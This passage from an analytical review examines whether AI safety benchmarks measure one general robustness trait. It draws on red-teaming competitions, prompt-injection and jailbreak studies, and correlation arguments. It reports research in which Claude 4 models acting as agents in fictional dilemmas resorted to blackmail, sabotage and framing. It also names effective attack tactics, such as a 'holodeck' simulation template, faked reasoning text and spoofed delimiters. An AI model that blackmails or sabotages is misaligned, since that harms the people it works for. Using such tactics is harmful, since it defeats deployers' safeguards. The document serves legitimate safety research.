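A larger gap in the argument is that nobody measured the safety-training recipes. The 13 models in the competition came from nine developers, six of which had only one model each. A difference between any two of those six families is a difference between two models, and it could come from their safety training, pretraining data, or size. To show that safety training is responsible, someone would have to vary it while keeping the base model the same.

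Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to a natural experiment. Gray Swan did not include it in the competition but later tested it with a collection of successful attacks, and 16% of them worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did much better than its predecessors on the jailbreaks in Giskard's Phare benchmark. The new model therefore improved on both kinds of attack, as the shared-training view predicts. However, Google may have trained separately for each kind, and the new model was presumably more capable too. The case also shows how easily one could explain away exceptions to the view. If we attribute every large change in scores within a family to a new training recipe that nobody outside the company can see, no ranking could count against premise 2.

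### What the transfer of attacks adds

The collection that Gray Swan tried on Gemini 3 Pro contained 2,679 attacks, up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. The organisers also reran them on all 13 competition models. Attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

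The results look more like a single scale that ranks attacks by strength and models by resistance than a set of unrelated weaknesses in each family. If the weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that beat Opus would be no more likely than any other to beat Qwen. On a perfect scale, an attack that beat Opus would beat every weaker model every time. But language models don't always give the same answer, and an attack often failed on the second try even against the model it had originally beaten. Transfer rates of 44 to 81% are therefore about as high as one could expect.

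Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The most widely successful template described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel, a "holodeck". With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All the attacks built on it came from one participant.

The scale is approximate. In the competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the reruns they succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Text faked to look like the model's own reasoning was among the most effective tactics against every group of models. Faked formatting and delimiters worked especially well on Claude and GPT, while models with published weights were more susceptible to other tactics. Participants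 could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which would make weaknesses look more widely shared than they are.

Uneven effort also limits the comparison between models, because participants could switch freely between them and a few skilled people account for a large share of the successes. It probably does not explain the ranking, since most models drew 130 to 160 attackers and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

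The organisers also turned off "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning that many models do before they answer, for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried only Kimi both ways, and the rerun attacks succeeded against it 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. If thinking helps other models too, Gemini had an advantage over Opus and GPT-5 and still did worst, so the setting does not explain the gap between them. But most of the rates describe models with thinking off, which many customers would not choose for difficult work.

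### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had run a larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Claude models were again the most robust. The same family therefore led with different attackers and older models, although Gray Swan organised both contests and their rates are not directly comparable.

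The ART results also fit the claim that capability is a poor predictor of robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks transferred especially well between these two models, and between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that models in the same family share particular weaknesses as well as a general level of resistance. But OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which are about equally capable, differed substantially in robustness. This difference counts against predicting robustness from model family, and it fits the shared-training explanation only if OpenAI changed its safety training between the two models.

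Zou and colleagues also found that differences between models matter little to a persistent attacker. They collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models were close to 100%, so families that rank clearly on a single attempt may become almost impossible to tell apart.

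ART comes closer than the Arena to testing refusal and injection together. Participants could attack directly, as the user, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data, and one group of scenarios covered prohibited content such as malicious code. In that group, direct attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on average and indirect attacks 15.9%. Across all groups, the averages were 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect attacks.

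These averages show that indirect attacks succeeded more often, which is compatible with a general trait because the same models could still be the most robust to both kinds of attack. Checking this would require each model's direct and indirect rates, but the published averages pool all the models. Even then, the direct attacks would only partly substitute for a cyber refusal benchmark, since in many of them the user was trying to make an agent break its deployer's rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

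### Whether safety training carries over to new situations

Training experiments can test premise 3, unlike rankings. Kutasov and colleagues worked on a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. When acting as AI agents in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to reach their goals.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

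Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of "difficult advice" chats worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The chats are much less similar to the test, because the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant offers advice, so the AI has no tools and nothing to gain. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate set of automated audits, where training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models showed the same difference. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on test-like dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas.

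Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, also generalized. It reduced the blackmail rate in another experiment from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

This is good evidence that the effects of safety training can spread well beyond its examples. But the spread was fragile. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the last step in preparing the advice chats, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no training. In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, so the disposition is not yet very general.

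The experiment most relevant to refusal and injection had the least dramatic result. Anthropic's older harmlessness training consisted mostly of harmful requests and jailbreaks in chat, much like a refusal benchmark. Kutasov and colleagues think this training was enough when people mainly chatted with the models, but left a gap once the models worked as agents with tools. That gap is a problem for the argument's conclusion because indirect injection mostly threatens agents.

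They then kept the same harmful requests but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Behaviour in the agent dilemmas improved faster with this training than with the plain chats. They call the improvement small but significant in the results section, but substantial in the introduction. So refusal training carried over to agents to some extent, at least when the training looked a little more like agent work. But the dilemmas test whether a model resists a temptation arising from its own goal, and training in ethics may not help much against an injected instruction that looks harmless.

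Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team has some interest in that conclusion, because it studies what happens inside models and this work matters more if training is unreliable. But the conclusion is also unflattering for a company to publish about its own product.

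The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of the data and chose to describe the techniques that had generalised surprisingly well. Their failures along the way are examples of what Lindsey describes. This suggests that safety training can carry over but usually does not. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on earlier. How far safety training spreads therefore depends partly on the training that came before it.

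### Carry-over within one kind of failure and between kinds

Controlled experiments on smaller models help separate two kinds of generalisation. A model trained on some jailbreaks may resist only new jailbreaks, or it may also resist prompt injections, as the general-trait view requires.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, give clear evidence of the first. Their method uses two copies of the same model. For jailbreaks, one copy, the teacher, sees a plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The other copy, the student, sees the same request disguised as a jailbreak and writes a response. For each token *y* in the response, the method computes

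δ = log P_student(*y* | jailbreak) − log P_teacher(*y* | plain request),

where both probabilities also take account of the response so far. Training reduces this difference on average, so the student learns to respond to the disguised request as it would have responded to the plain one. The older method, by contrast, has the student imitate a fixed set of answers that the teacher wrote in advance.

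Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. On average, the attackers succeeded on 97% of the test requests before any defence, about 5% after the older training and close to none after the new method. The abstract and introduction give conflicting figures for the older training, but the model-by-model results agree with 5%. Because only the training differed, this is much better evidence than the competitions offer that a training recipe can cause robustness.

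Training also helped on new examples in the other two tasks. Models trained to ignore a user's wrong opinion gave in 8.1% of the time on questions they had not seen, down from 15.4%. Models trained to mention safety facts did so more often in new subject areas. But Han and colleagues trained and tested for each failure separately, so their main results do not show whether jailbreak training made a model less likely to give in to a user's opinion. Prompt injection was not among the three tasks.

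In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods for ten failures, one at a time, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. In all ten cases, the model trained with the best method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

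That last result gives a reason to doubt premise 3, because scores on even two tests of the same failure can diverge if a developer trains for one of them. The main results do not show whether a fix for jailbreaks also helped against injection, because the agents developed the two fixes on different small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B for injection.

In a further run, Chen and colleagues had the agents work on all ten failures together in two larger models, and all ten improved. One recipe can therefore raise many safety scores, as the argument concludes, if its designers target every score. This does not depend on premise 3. A family trained this way would rank high on both refusal and injection tests, and either score would predict the other as long as the developer kept working on both. The prediction would fail for a kind of attack the developer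 had not thought to include.

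## The view that the benchmarks agree because they overlap

A model family can also do well on two tests because the tests overlap. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) defines a safety benchmark as a set of harmful goals, the attack prompts made from them, and a judge that decides whether each attack worked. Two benchmarks can therefore share harmful goals, attack templates, or a judge and its scoring rule. They can also become linked when developers use benchmark items in safety training.

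Refusal benchmarks overlap with each other in all four ways. They overlap much less with injection benchmarks, so overlap better explains why refusal scores agree than why a model family would do well on both kinds of test.

### Where the prompts come from

Makers of safety benchmarks increasingly reuse each other's prompts. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts*. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. The review left out datasets for models that write code, so it is weak evidence about cyber benchmarks.

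Many reused prompts come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a study of automated jailbreaks. Two well-known later benchmarks drew on it. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 requests, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has 313.

| Source of the requests | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
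|---|---|---|
| New to the benchmark | 55 | 221 |
| AdvBench | 18 | 25 |
| HarmBench and the contest that preceded it | 27 | 0 |
| DAN, a collection from a study of jailbreaks | 0 | 35 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0 | 12 |
| HarmfulQ | 0 | 11 |
| Three smaller sources | 0 | 9 |

AdvBench is the only source both benchmarks used, so they can share at most 18 reused requests. If both teams had picked from AdvBench at random, the benchmarks would share about one request (18 × 25 / 520).

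They may share more content than that, because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that more than 45% of AdvBench items were nearly identical to another item. Two benchmarks could therefore use different AdvBench items and still contain the same request.

### Thomson's argument

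The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and inferred that they differed in general intelligence. In 1916 the British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to generate scores that showed the same pattern without any general ability. Each imaginary test drew on many small elements, and the tests correlated because they shared some of those elements.

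Suppose that two 100-item tests share 40 items. Every item's result has the same variance across models, σ², and results on different items are independent, so a model that refuses one request is no more likely than any other model to refuse the next. Let *C* be a model's total on the 40 shared items, and *A* and *B* its totals on the 60 items found only in the first or second test. The two scores are then *C* + *A* and *C* + *B*. Only *C* appears in both, so their covariance is the variance of *C*, which is 40σ². Each score has a variance of 100σ². The correlation is

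r = 40σ² / √(100σ² × 100σ²) = 0.40.

These models have no general tendency to refuse, yet their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.40. For tests of n₁ and n₂ items that share *c* items, the same reasoning gives

r = c / √(n₁n₂).

Even if JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT shared all 18 possible AdvBench requests, the formula gives a correlation from shared prompts alone of only 18 / √(100 × 313), or about 0.10. The refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. Two tests of equal length would need to share 89% of their items for the overlap alone to produce a correlation that high.

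Chao and colleagues also broke down attack success rates by the source of the request, which allows a direct check. One of their attacks, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise a prompt until it works. On the 55 new requests, it succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-3.5, 58% against Vicuna (an open model built on Llama), 31% against GPT-4 and 0% against Llama 2. On the 18 AdvBench requests, the rates were 89%, 83%, 28% and 0%, respectively. The four models rank in the same order on two sets with no requests in common, so reused prompts can't explain the agreement. But the attack method and the judge were the same for both sets and could have contributed to it.

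The assumption of independent items is also unrealistic. A model that refuses to write one keylogger will probably refuse to write another, and even weak links between items add up over a long test. If the average correlation between any two different items is ρ, two tests of *n* items that share *c* of them correlate at

r = (c + (n² − c)ρ) / (n + n(n − 1)ρ).

If any two items correlate at ρ = 0.05, two 100-item tests with no items in common correlate at 0.84. Sharing 40 items raises this only to 0.90. Prompt reuse therefore adds little to a correlation that would be high anyway, and the more important question is why a model that refuses one request tends to refuse others.

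A general trait could explain why the benchmarks agree, but so could the kind of overlap Thomson described. His elements were smaller than test questions, so two different questions could draw on the same elements. Given enough tests of this kind, a statistician would find a latent factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from how scores vary together, even though no general ability had produced the scores.

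### Shared wording

Refusal benchmarks may overlap in their vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", that real attackers would have good reason to avoid. When they reworded the requests to remove these phrases but keep the malicious intent, the average attack success rate rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench, and by about as much on StrongREJECT. The rewording changed more than the vocabulary, so alarming words may not account for the whole increase.

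Results from cyber defence show more directly that vocabulary affects refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", but 11.2% of prompts that made the same requests without those words.

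A model that reacts to alarming words will score well on any refusal benchmark full of them, even if the benchmarks were developed independently. It will also refuse legitimate security work, so over-refusal tests can help identify it. But this sensitivity would not protect the model from prompt injections that contain no alarming words, such as an instruction to forward an email.

However, safety benchmarks differ in the subjects they emphasize. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five safety benchmarks by meaning and found distinct clusters. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.47, where 0 means they overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate. One benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. This is evidence against wholesale copying between benchmarks, but prompts about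 different subjects can still use equally alarming language.

### Malicious-code benchmarks

Reuse is less common among cyber benchmarks, though there are clear cases. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen malicious-code collections and found seven ways of writing or gathering prompts, from handwritten requests to prompts developed from malicious code on GitHub. One collection, JAWS-Bench, reuses 182 of the 473 prompts in the earlier RMCBench to test coding agents. If each model responded to these prompts the same way in both settings, Thomson's formula would give a correlation of 0.62 between RMCBench and that part of JAWS-Bench, even without a general trait.

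The same researchers also tried to create a common standard that separates requests for working code from requests for explanations. Young and Moody (2026) argue in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* that a single refusal rate hides which kind of request a model refuses. The difference matters because a user could run a finished keylogger immediately, but someone given only an explanation of how keyloggers work would still have to write one.

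To separate them, Young and Moody gave 3,133 prompts from four collections to five language models and asked whether each prompt requested code or knowledge. Each prompt got the label that at least three of the models chose. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876 (1 is perfect agreement). The finished bank contains 1,554 code requests: 632 from CySecBench, 473 from RMCBench, 320 from MalwareBench and 129 from AdvBench. Young and Moody kept another 388 AdvBench prompts as a comparison set of knowledge requests. All of RMCBench's prompts asked for code, but only about a quarter of AdvBench's did.

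This difference could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests, while model B refuses 80% and 70%. On the AdvBench prompts that Young and Moody kept, A would score 81% and B 78%. On RMCBench, A would score 40% and B 70%. Two benchmarks with a similar mix would rank the two models the same way, partly because of that mix. The format of code requests also matters. Young and Moody report that models refused 40% of RMCBench's plain-language requests but 12% of requests to continue or translate malicious code.

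The bank makes refusal rates easier to interpret, but Young and Moody did not check its labels against human judgement. Agreement on what a prompt asks for also does not show that models respond differently to code requests and knowledge requests, and for that they rely on their unpublished tests of thirteen coding models. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) expands the bank to 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests, and the distinction held up with new collections and a new panel of judges.

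The original bank also cannot be used to independently confirm a result from the benchmarks it combines. It contains all of RMCBench, so by Thomson's formula the shared items alone give a correlation of 0.55 between the bank and RMCBench.

### Shared attack templates

Jailbreak benchmarks can also share the wording around a request. In 2023, many people collected jailbreaks from one website, Jailbreak Chat. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) took 78 templates from it. StrongREJECT includes several attacks from the same site. One of them, a role-play template called AIM, is also one of the four attacks Chao and colleagues used for their first results.

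Those results show that a shared template can be misleading. AIM succeeded 90% of the time against Vicuna but never against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so popular. Their strongest attack, which combined a handwritten template with an automated search, had success rates of 78 to 93% across all four models. Two benchmarks that relied on AIM would have wrongly agreed that three of the four models were safe.

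The consortium MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to prevent this kind of overfitting. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, first in plain form and then with known types of jailbreak. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Those three may have been robust or may have failed to understand the altered requests. Maple and colleagues note that a developer can also train a model to reject any prompt that has the form of a jailbreak, even when its content is harmless. Keeping the exact attacks secret gives limited protection against that, because the types of attack are public.

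Templates are a more plausible link between refusal and injection than prompts are. Jailbreakers use role-play to get around refusals, and the most widely successful template in Gray Swan's injection competition used the claim that the model was inside a simulation. A model trained to distrust such framing might resist it whether it came from a user or a web page. But this would link injection resistance to scores on jailbroken requests, not plain ones.

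### Shared judges and scoring rules

The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 examples, 200 of them jailbreak attempts labelled by three experts. A simple search for refusal phrases classified 56% of the examples correctly, compared with 78% for HarmBench's judge and 91% for Llama 3 70B.

A shared judge does not always create false agreement. If it lowers every model's score by the same amount, the correlation between benchmarks stays the same. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. This error would change a ranking only if it affected some models more than others. For instance, a judge that identifies refusals by stock phrases would give a higher score to a model that always refuses in the same words.

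A shared judge can make scores on two unrelated tests correlate. Suppose that true scores on each test have a variance of 1 across models, and that the judge adds an error with a variance of 0.25 across models that is the same for a given model on both tests. The measured scores then correlate at 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. If the tests used different judges with unrelated errors, the correlation would be zero.

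Benchmarks with no prompts in common can still have judges with a common origin. StrongREJECT took no requests from HarmBench, but Souly and colleagues trained one of its two judges on 14,896 responses, 10,837 of which answered HarmBench prompts. That judge still ranked jailbreak methods much as people did (ρ = 0.90), whereas a search for refusal phrases tended to rank them in the opposite order (ρ = −0.39). Two accurate judges will agree because both are right, so their agreement is not an artefact of the overlap.

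Scoring rules can introduce a different kind of overlap. Souly and colleagues score each response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A useless answer therefore gets the same score as a refusal, as in CyberSecEval's attack-help test, so a weak model can look safe on both.

Many injection tests avoid these problems because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Errors in judging a refusal's tone or usefulness have no obvious way to affect that check. CyberSecEval is an exception because it uses judge models for both refusal and injection.

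### Benchmark items in training data

Developers can also train on material from public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. Chao and colleagues published their successful jailbreaks partly to help others train safer models. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) counts 1,803 plain-text responses to jailbreaks in their public files, 940 of them marked as successful. Software that gathers training data from the web could easily collect these responses, but this does not prove that any developer trained on them.

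Reused prompts also make it harder to keep training and test data apart. One experiment in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) trained a model on responses to AdvBench prompts and used JailbreakBench as a held-out test, but 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests came from AdvBench. The other 82 were new, so the result may still hold, but the test was not fully independent of the training data.

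*GuardNet* (2026) reports apparent memorisation in a security filter, a separate model that detects jailbreaks and injections. The filter scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data, but did worse than GuardNet's own detector on 200 prompts new to both. The comparison favours the paper's own system, and a filter is not a chat model, but a chat model trained to refuse could also memorise test prompts.

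JailbreakBench's results offer a rough test of this in older chat models. AdvBench had been public since July 2023, so if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse its requests, attacks should have failed more often on those than on new ones. Instead, the strongest attack succeeded on 89% of the AdvBench requests and 73% of the new ones. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of subjects. The comparison includes only 18 AdvBench requests, which is too few to rule out leakage. It also used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, and developers have since had years to train on the same list.

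Training on benchmark-like prompts can bring real improvement too. MOCHA, a malicious-code benchmark in Young and Moody's review, comes with a training set of 10,084 prompts. Training on it raised refusal rates by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test and up to 32.4% on other benchmarks. But this one training set raised scores on several benchmarks together, and a ranking would not show whether the set included anything about injection.

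### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether tests agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. Researchers measure each of at least two traits with at least two methods, then put all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Here the traits would be refusal and injection resistance, and the methods single-turn chat and agent tasks. Four tests would cover every combination:

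- **Refusal in chat:** the user asks for malware in a single message.
- **Injection in chat:** the user pastes in a document that contains a planted instruction.
- **Refusal as an agent:** the user tells an agent with a command line to break into a computer.
- **Injection as an agent:** the agent finds a planted instruction in an email while doing an honest user's work.

The same models take all four tests, and a higher score always means a safer model. Each cell below shows what two of the tests have in common.

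| | Refusal in chat | Injection in chat | Refusal as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injection in chat** | Method only | | |
| **Refusal as an agent** | Trait only | Neither | |
| **Injection as an agent** | Neither | Trait only | Method only |

The "neither" cells are the most informative. If robustness is a general trait, the correlations there should be clearly positive, perhaps 0.6 if the other cells are also around 0.6. If shared method explained all of the agreement, the "method only" cells would be high and the other four near zero. High correlations in the "trait only" cells alone would mean that refusal and injection resistance are separate abilities, each of which carries over from chat to agent work.

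Campbell and Fiske would have read high correlations everywhere, including in the "neither" cell, as a sign of failure. They wanted to show that tests measured distinct traits, so they looked for higher correlations between two measures of the same trait than between measures of different traits. The general-trait view, however, predicts high correlations everywhere.

The matrix controls only for overlap that the researchers vary. If one team wrote all four tests and used one judge, even the test pairs in the "neither" cells would share an author and a judge. High values in those cells could reflect a general trait, but they could also reflect general capability or a developer's separate training against both problems.

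None of the evaluations described so far fills the whole matrix. CyberSecEval tests refusal and injection mostly in chat, so its two scores belong in a "method only" cell. RMCBench and JAWS-Bench test refusal in chat and in agents, partly with identical prompts. In JAWS-Bench, attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when a model worked as an agent, but if the increase were the same for every model, the ranking would not change, and neither would the correlation. CAISI's comparison of jailbroken requests with agent hijacking comes closest to a "neither" cell, but it covers only three families.

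### How much overlap can explain

Overlap probably explains a substantial part of the agreement among refusal benchmarks, though copied prompts are seldom the main cause. Copied prompts could account for a correlation of at most about 0.10 between JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and that limit rises to 0.62 only in an extreme case such as RMCBench and JAWS-Bench. Alarming vocabulary, familiar templates and similar judges probably matter more, but nobody has measured their combined effect. Good scores on five such benchmarks should therefore count for much less than five independent pieces of evidence. They show that a model tends to refuse openly malicious requests, which is a much narrower trait than general robustness.

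Overlap is a weaker explanation for agreement between refusal and injection benchmarks. A request for ransomware and an instruction hidden in a calendar entry have almost no text in common, and the correct responses differ. Even if two 100-item tests shared five items, Thomson's formula would give a correlation of only 0.05. CAISI also keeps the items in its current refusal and hijacking tests private, which makes copying and leakage less likely. It still found DeepSeek's models far weaker than American ones on both tests.

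The two tests are still linked in some ways despite their private items. CAISI runs both, and both use published attacks that developers may have trained against. The hijacking test reduces this problem for injection by including model-specific attacks. Training against published attacks could explain some of the gap between families, but only by making some models harder to misuse with those attacks.

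## The view that general capability explains both scores

Scores on a refusal test and an injection test could rise together without any separate safety trait, even if the tests share no items. A model might do well on both because it is good at most things. A capable model may be better at noticing that a harmless-sounding script would install spyware, and at keeping track of which instructions came from its user and which came from a web page. Capable models also tend to be recent, and developers have done more safety work on recent models, which could also raise both scores.

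Capability could also make a model less safe, since a weak model may fail to decode a jailbreak or to carry out a planted instruction. Supporting this view therefore requires evidence that capability raises both scores, and that the scores are uncorrelated among equally capable models.

### A score for general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has four steps:

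1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, in a table with one row per model.
2. Rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across models. This sum is a model's capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variance in the table.
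4. Turn every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute Spearman's correlation between its scores and the capability scores.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

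| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability, base models | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −0.79 | −0.43 |
| HarmBench, computer-optimised suffixes (GCG) | −0.62 | −0.28 |
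| CyberSecEval 2, requests for attack help | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | −0.17 | −0.19 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, but the refusal and jailbreak tests did not. More capable chat models gave safer answers to requests for attack help (a correlation of 0.40) but were slightly worse at resisting injection (−0.19). If capability were the only link between those two scores, their correlation would be roughly the product of these figures, −0.08, so capability could not have made the scores rise together in these models.

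The figures are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for attack help is barely significant and the one for injection is not. The 26 models also came from only eight developers.

The difference between base and chat models is perhaps more informative. Weak base models often write nothing useful, which counts as safe on these benchmarks, and this probably explains the negative correlations in the base column. The correlation for attack help was 0.60 higher among chat models than among base models, while the correlation for injection was almost the same. A plausible reason is that developers at the time trained their models to refuse malicious requests but did little about planted instructions.

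### Results from newer models

Those chat models all had published weights and are now more than two years old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was only 0.08. Adding newer models, for a total of 41, raised it to 0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). The relation may have turned from weakly negative to weakly positive since 2024, but the two studies used different jailbreaks, and the rise from 0.08 to 0.34 could be due to chance.

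Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models from 31 families in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the exceptions. The study included only single-turn tests, so its results don't cover agent hijacking.

Capability also explains little of the variation in robustness to attacks against agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared GPQA scores with robustness to attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 competition and found that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). The correlation of −0.31 in the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena implies the same share. A larger model can even be less robust than a smaller one from the same family. In *INFUSE* (2026),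 a benchmark of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

### Holding capability constant

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would move together among models of equal capability. If *R* is the refusal score, *I* the injection score and *C* capability, the formula is

r(RI, given C) = (r_RI − r_RC × r_IC) / √((1 − r_RC²)(1 − r_IC²)).

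Suppose refusal and injection scores have a correlation of 0.60, and capability has a correlation of 0.80 with refusal and 0.75 with injection. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for capability is then 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75, which is zero. Capability accounts for the whole correlation, so a buyer comparing equally capable models could not use their refusal scores to predict their injection scores. If capability instead has a correlation of 0.50 with each score, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, and most of the original correlation remains.

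In one set of real scores, there was no positive correlation for capability to explain. Wang and colleagues ran two benchmarks on 19 models: AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes for a malicious user, and the injection benchmark InjecAgent. The two safety scores had a correlation of −0.33. For the 18 models with a full set of published scores, the correlation is about −0.22. Capability, as measured by GPQA, correlates with the AgentHarm score at about 0.10 and with the InjecAgent score at about 0.30. Controlling for GPQA, the correlation between the two safety scores is about −0.27. The sample is small, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe.

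Errors in measuring capability also affect the result. In the example where the partial correlation fell to zero, suppose random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the capability scores. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 shrink to about 0.72 and 0.67, and the partial correlation becomes 0.23 instead of zero. A researcher could easily mistake that remainder for a safety trait. Exams such as MMLU and GPQA are imperfect measures for this purpose because they test knowledge and reasoning but not tool use.

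### Release date and safety effort

A more serious objection is that adjusting for capability may remove a real effect of safety training. A developer's newest model is usually its most capable and often has the most safety training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Developers seldom publish model size, so researchers can't easily use it to separate capability from safety training. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) therefore used release date as a stand-in for size.

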